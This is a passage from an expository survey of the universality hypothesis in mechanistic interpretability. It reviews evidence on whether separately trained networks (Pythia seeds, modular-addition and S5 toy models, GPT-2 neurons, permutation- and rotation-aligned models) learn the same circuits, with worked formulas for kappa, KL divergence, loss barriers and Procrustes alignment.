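If the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, a finding about one model would apply to every later model. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could consult instead of starting afresh with each network. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which only some lessons carry over.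 Even in the best case, researchers would still have to locate known circuits in each new model.

Automated tools could make universality less important, because a developer could analyze every new model from scratch. Trott partly agrees but replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble one another, and how, to make sense of all the results.

### Fifty runs of one model family

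Testing the hypothesis across seeds takes many runs of the same model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs of the Pythia language models. Together with five existing runs, these gave ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A new seed changed both the initial weights and how the code shuffled documents and packed them into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

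Most runs of the same size developed similarly. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose at about the same time and reached similar levels. Probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, began to improve at around step 1,000 and mostly leveled off near step 10,000 of 143,000.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the models' representations remain similar across seeds, but their measurements support a narrower claim. They trained a new probe for each model, so equal scores mean that the same information was about equally easy to extract, not that the models encoded it in the same way. They also measured how the representations changed between successive checkpoints of the same run, but did not use this measure to compare runs directly.

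In two outlier runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, the loss spiked during training and accuracy fell sharply. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted every checkpoint into one of five states using statistics of its weights, such as their size and variance. The other runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers skipped a state and later fell back to an earlier one, departing from the usual order long before their accuracy dropped. But the sequence of states predicted final performance reliably only after about 120,000 steps, too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

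The two failures in the fifty runs both occurred among the ten runs of the largest model. The timing of the states also varied more at that size. With outliers excluded, the first change of state came at about step 18,000, give or take 22,600, compared with 5,000, give or take 700, in the smallest model. The largest model has only 410 million parameters, so these runs can't show whether training is even more erratic in larger models.

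Similar accuracy did not mean identical answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000, kappa stayed near 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is for random guesses among four options, two models with a kappa of 0.5 choose the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

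### When heads appear and where

Trott's study of heads that attend to the preceding token drew on these runs. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

R = (1/(n − 1)) · [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)],

where A(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to token j. A head that always looks exactly one token back scores 1. The growth curves that correlated at 0.99 between seeds track the highest score of any head at each checkpoint.

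That correlation is less striking given that models of different sizes correlated at 0.95. Any two curves that stay flat, rise once at around step 1,000 and then level off will correlate strongly, so the correlation is mainly evidence of shared timing. In larger models, however, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) also found that a behavior developed at a similar time across seeds but in different layers. It examined how models use a neighboring word to interpret an ambiguous one, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, attention to the clarifying word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

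Rivière and Trott take this as a sign that different mechanisms can support the same ability. The result is also compatible with a single mechanism that appears in two places. In their sentences, the clarifying word came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the preceding token would also score highly. Trott had found such heads in the same two layers, so the two studies may have tracked many of the same heads. Rivière and Trott disabled heads to check that they contributed to the ability, but did not repeat this test across seeds.

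The positions of induction heads can vary even more. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three runs started from the same random weights except in the embeddings, but used different data orders and tokenizers. None of the 144 heads served as an induction head in more than one run. When the starting weights instead came from a model that already had an induction circuit, pairs of runs shared 83% to 87% of the heads that either run used for induction. Position therefore depended heavily on what the network had already learned, and the architecture alone did not determine it.

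*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows how a run can arrive at one of several possible locations for a circuit. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can form an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The starting weights influenced which pair formed the circuit, sometimes indirectly. A large starting weight in one circuit sometimes helped a second circuit form, apparently because the first hindered the third. These circuits are inequivalent solutions because they occupy different layers, but all three carry out the same algorithm.

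### Similar organization in four small models

Agreement may be easier to see above the level of individual heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four seeds of a three-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They calculated a susceptibility for each head and each token in a text. Roughly, this measures whether small changes to the head's weights that harm the model's predictions overall also harm its prediction of that token. If so, the head supports the prediction, and if the prediction improves instead, the head works against it.

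Each token thus received 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues mapped the tokens with UMAP, a method that places points with similar numbers close together. On the map of their main run, repeated phrases gathered along one side as the induction circuit formed, and long strings of spaces formed a separate "fin". The maps from the other three seeds had much the same layout, although different heads produced it. Wang and colleagues call this shared layout a universal body plan.

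Susceptibilities are better evidence of function than attention patterns, because they depend on what happens when the weights change. In the main run, one axis, whether the heads as a whole supported or opposed a token, accounted for 95% of the variation. Any run with such a dominant axis would produce a long, thin map, so a shared shape is less informative than the second axis, which distinguished the heads of the induction circuit in all four seeds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP can distort distances, that the fin probably results partly from their tokenizer, and that larger models may behave differently.

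### Circuits that change their members

Before these comparisons of seeds, the main evidence that circuits are stable came from following them through training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced the circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply the name Mary.

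The circuit for this task works in three steps. Some heads detect that John's name has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. In the 160-million-parameter model, one of the copying heads started copying after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, but the algorithm stayed the same through such changes. Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the damage with that from disabling every head that could have contributed. Throughout training, the responsible heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for more than 70% in the last step.

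Tigges and colleagues had only one run of each model size, so they could not compare seeds. Their results are still indirect evidence, since models of different sizes cannot share the same initial weights. But one run per size is too few to separate the effect of size from that of chance. For instance, the smallest model in this comparison did not use a type of head that the larger ones used to detect the repeated name, but another seed of the same size might have. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

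The heads that make up a circuit change during training in larger models too. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the induction circuit at its first appearance with the final one in three models of about a billion parameters. The two versions shared about a third of their combined heads. New heads joined in all three models, and in two of them some of the early heads also dropped out. Since a single run can fail to match its own earlier circuit head for head, it is unreasonably strict to require that two separate runs have circuit heads in the same positions.

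### Whether coarse agreement is enough

The studies of separate seeds mostly agree on which functions appear and when, but much less on where in the network they are located. This is good evidence that separate runs learn the same functions in the same order, at least for simple circuits in small models. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because several of them reused the same Pythia runs.

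The main objection is that two models can match on coarse measures while their mechanisms differ. Falling loss is the clearest example. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and two untrained models give each of 100 possible words a probability of 1%. After some training, one model gives the two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the other gives them 20% and 80%. The expected loss of both models has fallen from 4.61 to 0.92, but their predictions, which were identical before training, now differ.

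Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found this pattern in five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. They measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models assign to the next token s, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. In the example above, it rises from 0 to 0.83. In the Pythia models, predictions from different seeds grew more alike between steps 16 and 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, even though the loss kept falling.

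After that the seeds slowly converged again, faster in larger models. Seeds of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab report that the outputs of 1.7-billion-parameter models with different seeds and data also became more similar over training. Both results fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' representations converge as the models improve. But the results concern outputs, and two models can produce the same outputs by different means.

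Finer measurements can also reveal differences inside the models. *Convergent Evolution* compared the periodic components of number embeddings in transformers and linear recurrent networks. Both learned the same frequencies, but probes did not work equally well on their embeddings, a difference that comparing the frequencies alone would have missed.

Defenders of universality reply that explanations need only the coarse level. Wang and colleagues think that chance determines which heads do which jobs, while the architecture and the data partly determine the overall organization. Trott argues that two circuits probably need to match only in function to count as doing the same thing, just as different animals can achieve the same end by different means. For example, an account of the induction circuit predicts that disabling the heads that attend to the preceding token will impair the copying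 of repeated phrases. That prediction can hold in every run, whichever layers the heads are in.

This reply works only if the coarse description predicts what an intervention will do. "Returns the larger of two numbers" is true of both ReLU networks described earlier, yet switching off the corresponding unit changes their answers differently. Disabling heads that have similar attention patterns in nine seeds could also have different effects in different seeds. Tigges and colleagues' method of disabling the heads for each step would test this more directly if someone applied it to all ten seeds of a model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions about a subject such as a disease from circuits examined in only one training run.

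The coarse level is also less adequate for unusual inputs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that seeds agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. A shared account of how models handle ordinary text may therefore be little help in predicting how they respond to rare inputs, and safety testers often look for failures on such inputs.

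## The view that separate runs learn different mechanisms

The opposing view is that networks can learn different mechanisms for the same task, and that the random seed helps determine which one. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic, because researchers can test them on every possible input and compare their internals with known mathematics.

### Frequencies in modular addition

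Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around like the hours on a clock. Networks trained on this task often arrange them in a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. Since k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle, there are 56 different frequencies.

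A network that uses one frequency can score each candidate answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, so a small error can make the network choose the wrong one. A second frequency helps because numbers that are close on one circle can be far apart on another. If the network adds the scores for frequencies 1 and 10, the gap grows from about 0.0015 to 0.15. The first transformers that researchers analyzed on this task used three to eight frequencies, according to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They also found that the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

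Nothing in the task favors one frequency over another. Multiplying every number by the same m between 1 and 112 keeps all the sums correct, because ma + mb = m(a + b). This task symmetry turns a network with frequency k into one with frequency km, since the number a is now represented by the angle 2πk(ma)/113. Because 113 is prime, for any two frequencies some m turns one into the other, so a network that learns only a few of the 56 has broken the symmetry. The training data can make some frequencies slightly more likely than others, because they usually contain only a random part of the addition table.

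Two runs can still learn sets of frequencies that no relabelling turns into each other. There are 27,720 ways to pick three frequencies out of 56, and multiplication turns each set into only 55 others, so the sets fall into 495 separate families. For example, no multiplier m turns the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 2 and 4.

Whether a network learns only some of the possible frequencies depends on its design. McCracken and colleagues note that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every frequency, so the symmetry stays intact and the set of learned frequencies doesn't depend on the seed. When they added more layers or a trainable embedding, the networks learned far fewer frequencies.

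### Permutations and inequivalent solutions

In other tasks, even the individual options differ in kind. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as performing both.

A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a so that multiplying matrices matches combining rearrangements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The smallest useful one for S5 is the sign, a single number that is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The sign alone narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and identifies every rearrangement. Apart from a trivial one that treats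 all rearrangements alike, S5 has four more that cannot be split into smaller ones: one with 4 × 4 matrices, two with 5 × 5 and one with 6 × 6.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks work in three steps:

1. Convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. With a suitable representation, this is largest only when c = ab.

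Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and each frequency k is a representation. Relabelling can turn one frequency into another, but no relabelling of S5 turns a 4 × 4 representation into a 5 × 5 one, or exchanges the two 4 × 4 representations. Networks that use different representations of S5 have therefore learned inequivalent solutions.

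### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, the models share underlying principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the group S5 that differed only in their seed. Most learned two representations, typically the sign and standard representations, but some learned more. The second 4 × 4 representation and the two 5 × 5 ones appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 one never did. Networks also learned them in different orders, although the sign consistently came first. In further tests on seven groups, with four seeds for each of two architectures, every network appeared to use the same three steps but not always the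 same representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak universality held and strong universality failed.

These differences do not show in the networks' answers, because S5 has only 14,400 pairs of inputs and two networks that get all of them right must give the same answers. But the differences would matter to someone who wanted to reuse an intervention. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, removing the standard representation of ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random. In a network that had never learned this representation, the same intervention would remove nothing.

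Some representations appeared much more often than others across the 50 seeds, so the distribution of outcomes may be predictable even when the outcome of a single run is not.

### A dispute over the S5 algorithm

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed the three-step algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the S5 experiment with the same architecture and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. They concluded that the neurons test where individual objects end up.

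Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to position 5. This happens exactly when the first rearrangement moves object 1 to some position j and the second moves whatever is in position j to position 5. Each input adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's sum, depending on the position involved. The two inputs have opposite signs for the same position, so they cancel when the positions match. A nonzero sum therefore means that object 1 does not move to position 5. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and position, a network can identify any rearrangement. Each test picks out a coset, which here is the set of all rearrangements that move a given object to a given position.

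A ReLU neuron responds to a nonzero sum only if the sum is positive. If the coset account is right, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should make the networks more accurate, because the neurons would then respond to negative sums too. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account had not predicted this improvement.

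Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both accounts were incomplete. They found that the neurons work with a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the standard representation, this set has five vectors, and a complete circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair, or 25. The other 4 × 4 representation needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons. This would explain why networks learn the standard one more often. Among the other representations, too, networks more often learn those that need fewer vectors.

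Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without running every input. Among 100 networks trained on S5 from different starting weights, the method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45. It guaranteed nothing for about half, although those networks were accurate. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. Forty-five of the 100 networks departed from the new explanation, for instance by lacking some of the expected pairs of vectors. Some of these also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that they had settled in a worse local minimum. Runs can therefore differ in how complete the circuit is as well as in which representation it uses.

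The dispute also affects how to count differences between runs. Stander and colleagues found that circuits based on the same kind of coset could use either of the two 5 × 5 representations, depending on the run. Under the matrix account, these are two different circuits, but Stander and colleagues consider their behavior identical. Some of the evidence against strong universality therefore depends on which description of the algorithm is right. Runs differ under either description, though, because only some networks learned a 5 × 5 representation.

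### Clocks and pizzas

A similar argument concerns modular addition, for which *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that start from the same circular embedding of the inputs. The clock algorithm adds the two inputs' angles, x and y, much as a person works out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. This requires multiplication, which attention can perform, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

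The pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between a and b. For addition modulo p, with w = 2πk/p, this midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. The network can find the answer by working out which line, or thin slice of the pizza, contains the midpoint. The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different scores:

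clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because the midpoint of two opposite numbers gives no information about their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center even though their sums differ. Networks can compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

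Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, and the clock pattern in one with ordinary attention. When they kept only the three main circles, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the clock network's stayed at 100%. They then trained networks with attention partway between uniform and ordinary. Pizza networks were more common when attention was closer to uniform and clock networks when it was closer to ordinary, and wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary to make the switch. These runs differed in design as well as in seed, so they show mainly that architecture affects the algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

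Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks actually run the same algorithm. Their argument begins with the total input to a neuron in the first hidden layer, which is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ = ψ in every neuron, the inputs are all combinations of two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, so the possible inputs form a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons receive both original points, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock algorithm requires neurons to receive the sum of the angles, which neurons of this form cannot do.

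Across hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were nearly equal whether attention was uniform or ordinary. In the clock network that Zhong and colleagues released, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of same-frequency neurons, as in a pizza network. A torus appeared only in networks that received a and b through separate inputs. Because projecting a torus onto two dimensions gives the pizza's disc, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all these networks use versions of one structure. They also conclude that the pizza and the clock are therefore no longer a counterexample to universality.

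This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin the computation in nearly the same way. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the computation is the same, because removing the smaller circles damaged one network but not the other. The theorem applies only to neurons of the assumed form, so it does not cover networks that arrange the numbers along a line.

McCracken and colleagues offer a more general description that covers both algorithms. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the groups for several frequencies have only one number in common. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Even if this description fits every network, runs that share the algorithm can still differ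 in their frequencies, which is again weak universality.

### Attention heads across fifty retrains

Deciding what counts as the same mechanism is harder in a language model, because nobody has a complete mathematical description of the task. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, by Bali, Stanley and colleagues, therefore compares the attention patterns of heads. They trained 26 configurations of small transformers, changing only the seed between runs of the same configuration. They retrained 24 of these, which had two, four or eight layers, 50 times each. The other two were versions of the 12-layer GPT-2-small, which they retrained five times each.

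To measure the stability of a head h, Bali and colleagues ran 100 prompts through one model and recorded the head's attention matrix for each. They did the same for every head in the same layer of another run. The similarity of two heads is the cosine of the angle between their matrices, treated as long lists of numbers, and averaged over prompts. The score for h is its similarity to the best match in each other run, averaged over the runs:

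S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₙ maxⱼ [average over prompts p of cos(A_h(p), A_{n,j}(p))],

where N is the number of runs, A_h(p) is the attention matrix of h on prompt p, and A_{n,j}(p) is the matrix of head j in run n. Searching for the best match means that a mere reordering of heads does not lower the score.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average head stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again toward the final layer. The dip was deeper in models with more layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched a head in the same layer, though those in the middle layers often matched one in a neighboring layer. Weight decay made heads more stable in most of the deeper models.

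A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of a head's function carries over. Attention weights are never negative, so even very different heads have a positive similarity. Compare a head that always attends to the preceding token with one that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a prompt of n tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n),

which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for fifty. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability on longer prompts.

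Taking the best match also raises the score. If unrelated heads had similarities averaging 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of eight would average about 0.64 and the best of sixteen about 0.68. The formula does not correct for this increase, and it lets several heads share the same match. The scores therefore probably overstate how well individual heads recur. Heads in early and late layers also resembled one another more than heads in the middle layers did. A good match is easier to find when all the candidates are similar, so part of the dip may reflect greater variety among the middle heads.

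Unstable heads would matter less if the model could do without them. To test this, Bali and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Within each layer, they then correlated the heads' stability with the damage from removing them. The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to be negative in later layers, meaning that less stable heads there were somewhat more important. With only eight heads per layer, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 in size to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The result is a reason to examine unstable heads, but not strong evidence that the most important heads vary most.

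The attention matrices also omit what a head does with the tokens it attends to, as in Trott's study of Pythia. Two heads can attend to different words that carry the same information. Different attention patterns in the middle layers therefore do not establish that the models use different algorithms.

Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream, to which all the heads add their results, between runs. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar and is unaffected by rotation. The CKA scores were consistently higher than the head scores, but the two measures have different scales, so the gap has no clear meaning. Greater agreement in the stream is still plausible, because different heads can divide the same work differently and produce a similar total. A description of the total could then apply to a new run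 even if a description of any single head does not.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

In an earlier study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found much less agreement when they compared individual neurons across five seeds each of GPT-2-small and GPT-2-medium, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the average they got by matching the same neuron against random mixtures of neurons, which removes the advantage of picking the best of many candidates.

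Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the remainder was above 0.5. They found that 4.16% of neurons were universal in GPT-2-small and 1.23% in GPT-2-medium. They acknowledged that the threshold was arbitrary, and a different one would change the commonly quoted range of 1% to 5%. But neurons that matched well in one other run usually matched well in all of them, so the universal neurons seem to be a stable group rather than chance matches.

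Many of the universal neurons had simple functions, such as responding to a particular letter, to medical text, or to a comma in the preceding position. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study, followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Although most neurons are not universal, removing the universal ones made the models' predictions significantly worse.

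The low percentage is still weak evidence that the models learn different features. Suppose two features, x and y, are independent and equally variable. One model has a neuron for each, and another has neurons for x + y and x − y. The two models contain the same information, but no neuron in one has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. If the second model spreads each feature evenly over 100 neurons, the highest correlation can be as low as 0.1. Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that single neurons are often the wrong unit of analysis.

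## The view that separate runs differ only by a change of coordinates

On this view, separate runs learn the same features and combine them in the same way, but their units are ordered differently or their features lie along different directions. Most differences between trained models would then come from parameter symmetries. A researcher could find the change of coordinates that maps one model to another and use it to translate findings between them.

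This claim is stronger than universality. Two models could contain the same features and still connect them differently, whereas symmetry copies match in every respect once aligned. Small networks trained on the group S5 are an exception because they reach inequivalent solutions, so supporters apply the claim only to most solutions that ordinary training finds.

This view would help explain why Gurnee and colleagues found so few matching neurons. If one run has neurons for x and y and another has neurons for x + y and x − y, no neuron in the first run matches one in the second well, but a 45-degree rotation of the second pair recovers x and y, apart from a constant factor.

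### Matching hidden units

The simplest kind of alignment only reorders units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe three ways to find a good order. One of them runs both models on the same examples and computes a similarity S(i, j) between unit i of model A and unit j of model B, by multiplying their activations on each example and adding up the products. It then looks for the pairing π that maximizes the total

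S(1, π(1)) + S(2, π(2)) + … + S(m, π(m)).

Matching each unit in turn to its most similar available partner can miss the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose A's first unit has similarities of 10 and 9 with B's two units, and A's second unit has similarities of 8 and 1. Pairing the two first units, which are the most similar, leaves the second units with a similarity of only 1, for a total of 11. The opposite pairing gives 9 + 8 = 17. Finding the highest total is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. They don't have to try every pairing, which would be impossible for a layer of 512 units because it has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible pairings.

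Another method compares the weights directly and needs no data. Reordering the units in one layer changes the order of the next layer's inputs, so the best order for each layer depends on the others. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers together is computationally intractable in general. They instead reorder the units in one layer at a time, holding the other layers fixed, until nothing improves. This usually takes seconds to minutes. Their third method searches for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It works best but needs far more computation.

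### Linear mode connectivity

To check an alignment, researchers often mix the two sets of weights. If matched units do the same job, their averaged weights should still do it. The loss barrier measures how much worse the mixtures are:

barrier = max over t of L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)),

where θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. Linear mode connectivity means that the barrier is close to zero.

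The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows how a symmetry can create a barrier. Without weight decay, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give a loss of zero. Their midpoint is a = b = 0, where the network always outputs zero and the loss is ½. Flipping the signs of both weights in one network makes its weights identical to the other's and removes the barrier, without changing the function either network computes.

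Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that barriers exist between most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent only because the solutions order their units differently. After a suitable permutation of units, these solutions would all lie in one region of low loss, with no barrier between any two of them.

Ainsworth and colleagues found good evidence for this view in some image classifiers. Alignment removed the barrier between networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and between very wide networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Networks of ordinary width still had a barrier on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%. Connectivity developed gradually during training, and they could not find it early on.

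Later work extended the result to networks with other kinds of normalization, but it still depends on width. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 image classifiers at each of several widths. The barriers remained large after reordering at the standard width and at twice that width. At 16 times the standard width, moving every weight of a network 10% of the way toward the corresponding weight of an aligned partner (t = 0.1) raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving equally far in a random direction had almost no effect. The aligned networks therefore shared something useful but weren't identical, since mixing identical weights would have changed nothing.

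Even if each pair of networks can be linearly connected after reordering their units, one set of coordinates may not work for all of them. A shared set would require *simultaneous linear connectivity*, in which one reordering of each network aligns it with all the others. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), existing evidence supports only a separate reordering for each pair, although barriers among three networks did shrink as the networks became wider. This matters for reusing one reference model's unit labels in other networks, because aligning A with B and B with C might not align A with C.

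Mathematical results are more limited. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in certain linear networks with at least two hidden units per layer, a path of zero loss joins any two perfect solutions after a suitable reordering, but the path can be curved. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no reordering connects. Ordinary training does not seem to find these, so whether the conjecture holds depends on which solutions training reaches as well as on the network's design. Bürgin and colleagues found that under some modified designs, training puts the same features on the same neurons in every run, so these networks may need no alignment.

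### Transformers need more than reordering

Transformers have further symmetries, including rotations of the residual stream. Theus and colleagues used these to align small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The barrier was 1.69 without alignment, 0.45 with the best reordering, and zero when they also rotated the residual stream. For two small GPT-2-style language models, the barrier was 4.35 without alignment, 1.58 with reordering, and 0.41 with rotation as well. If the loss is measured in nats, a barrier of 0.41 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token is about a third lower for the worst mixture than for the original models.

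Theus and colleagues obtained the lowest barriers by adjusting the alignment to reduce the loss of the mixed networks. The alignment could use only exact symmetries, so it did not change what either original model computed. But the barrier measures only average loss on ordinary data, so two models with a low barrier between them could still disagree on rare inputs or respond differently to an intervention.

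Researchers have not found the same connectivity in larger experiments. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, retrained different parts of image and language transformers from new random weights. They reliably found low barriers when they retrained only the first attention layer and froze the rest. When they retrained the whole model, they found low barriers only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or three large text collections. Freezing the other layers probably kept the barriers low by fixing the coordinates of the new layer's inputs and outputs.

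Tran and colleagues also showed that each architecture needs its own set of maps. Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on a token's position. With this encoding, the opposite change to a head's keys cancels an invertible change to its queries only if the change rotates and rescales the coordinates in pairs. In tests on small models, matching only the order of heads left between 41% and 96% of the barrier, depending on the setting. Also aligning the coordinates inside each head left between 7% and 12%.

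A barrier that remains after alignment does not prove that two models are inequivalent, because a better alignment might exist. Tran and colleagues note that nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer or a general way to prove that an alignment is the best possible. Their procedure, for instance, aligned attention heads and MLP units but did not fit a rotation of the residual stream, a step that had greatly reduced the barrier in Theus and colleagues' language models. The conjecture is therefore hard to refute, and it has little direct support for large language models.

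### Fitting a rotation

Researchers can also compare activations without mixing any weights. They run both models on the same text and put the activations in matrices A and B, with one row per token. Subtracting the average row from each matrix removes any constant offset. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation R that brings B as close as possible to A:

minimize ‖BR − A‖² subject to RᵀR = I.

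The notation ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The condition allows reflections as well as rotations, but no stretching. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

BᵀA = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ.

The formula keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch Σ. As an example in two dimensions, suppose model A represents two tokens as (2, 0) and (0, 1), and model B represents them as (0, 2) and (−1, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, the example skips the subtraction of averages. Then

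BᵀA = [0 −1; 4 0] and R = [0 −1; 1 0],

where a semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying B's vectors by R gives (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the match is perfect. If model B had represented the second token as (−2, 0), the best R would be the same, but it would give (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). A rotation cannot correct a difference in relative size.

### A rotation between language models

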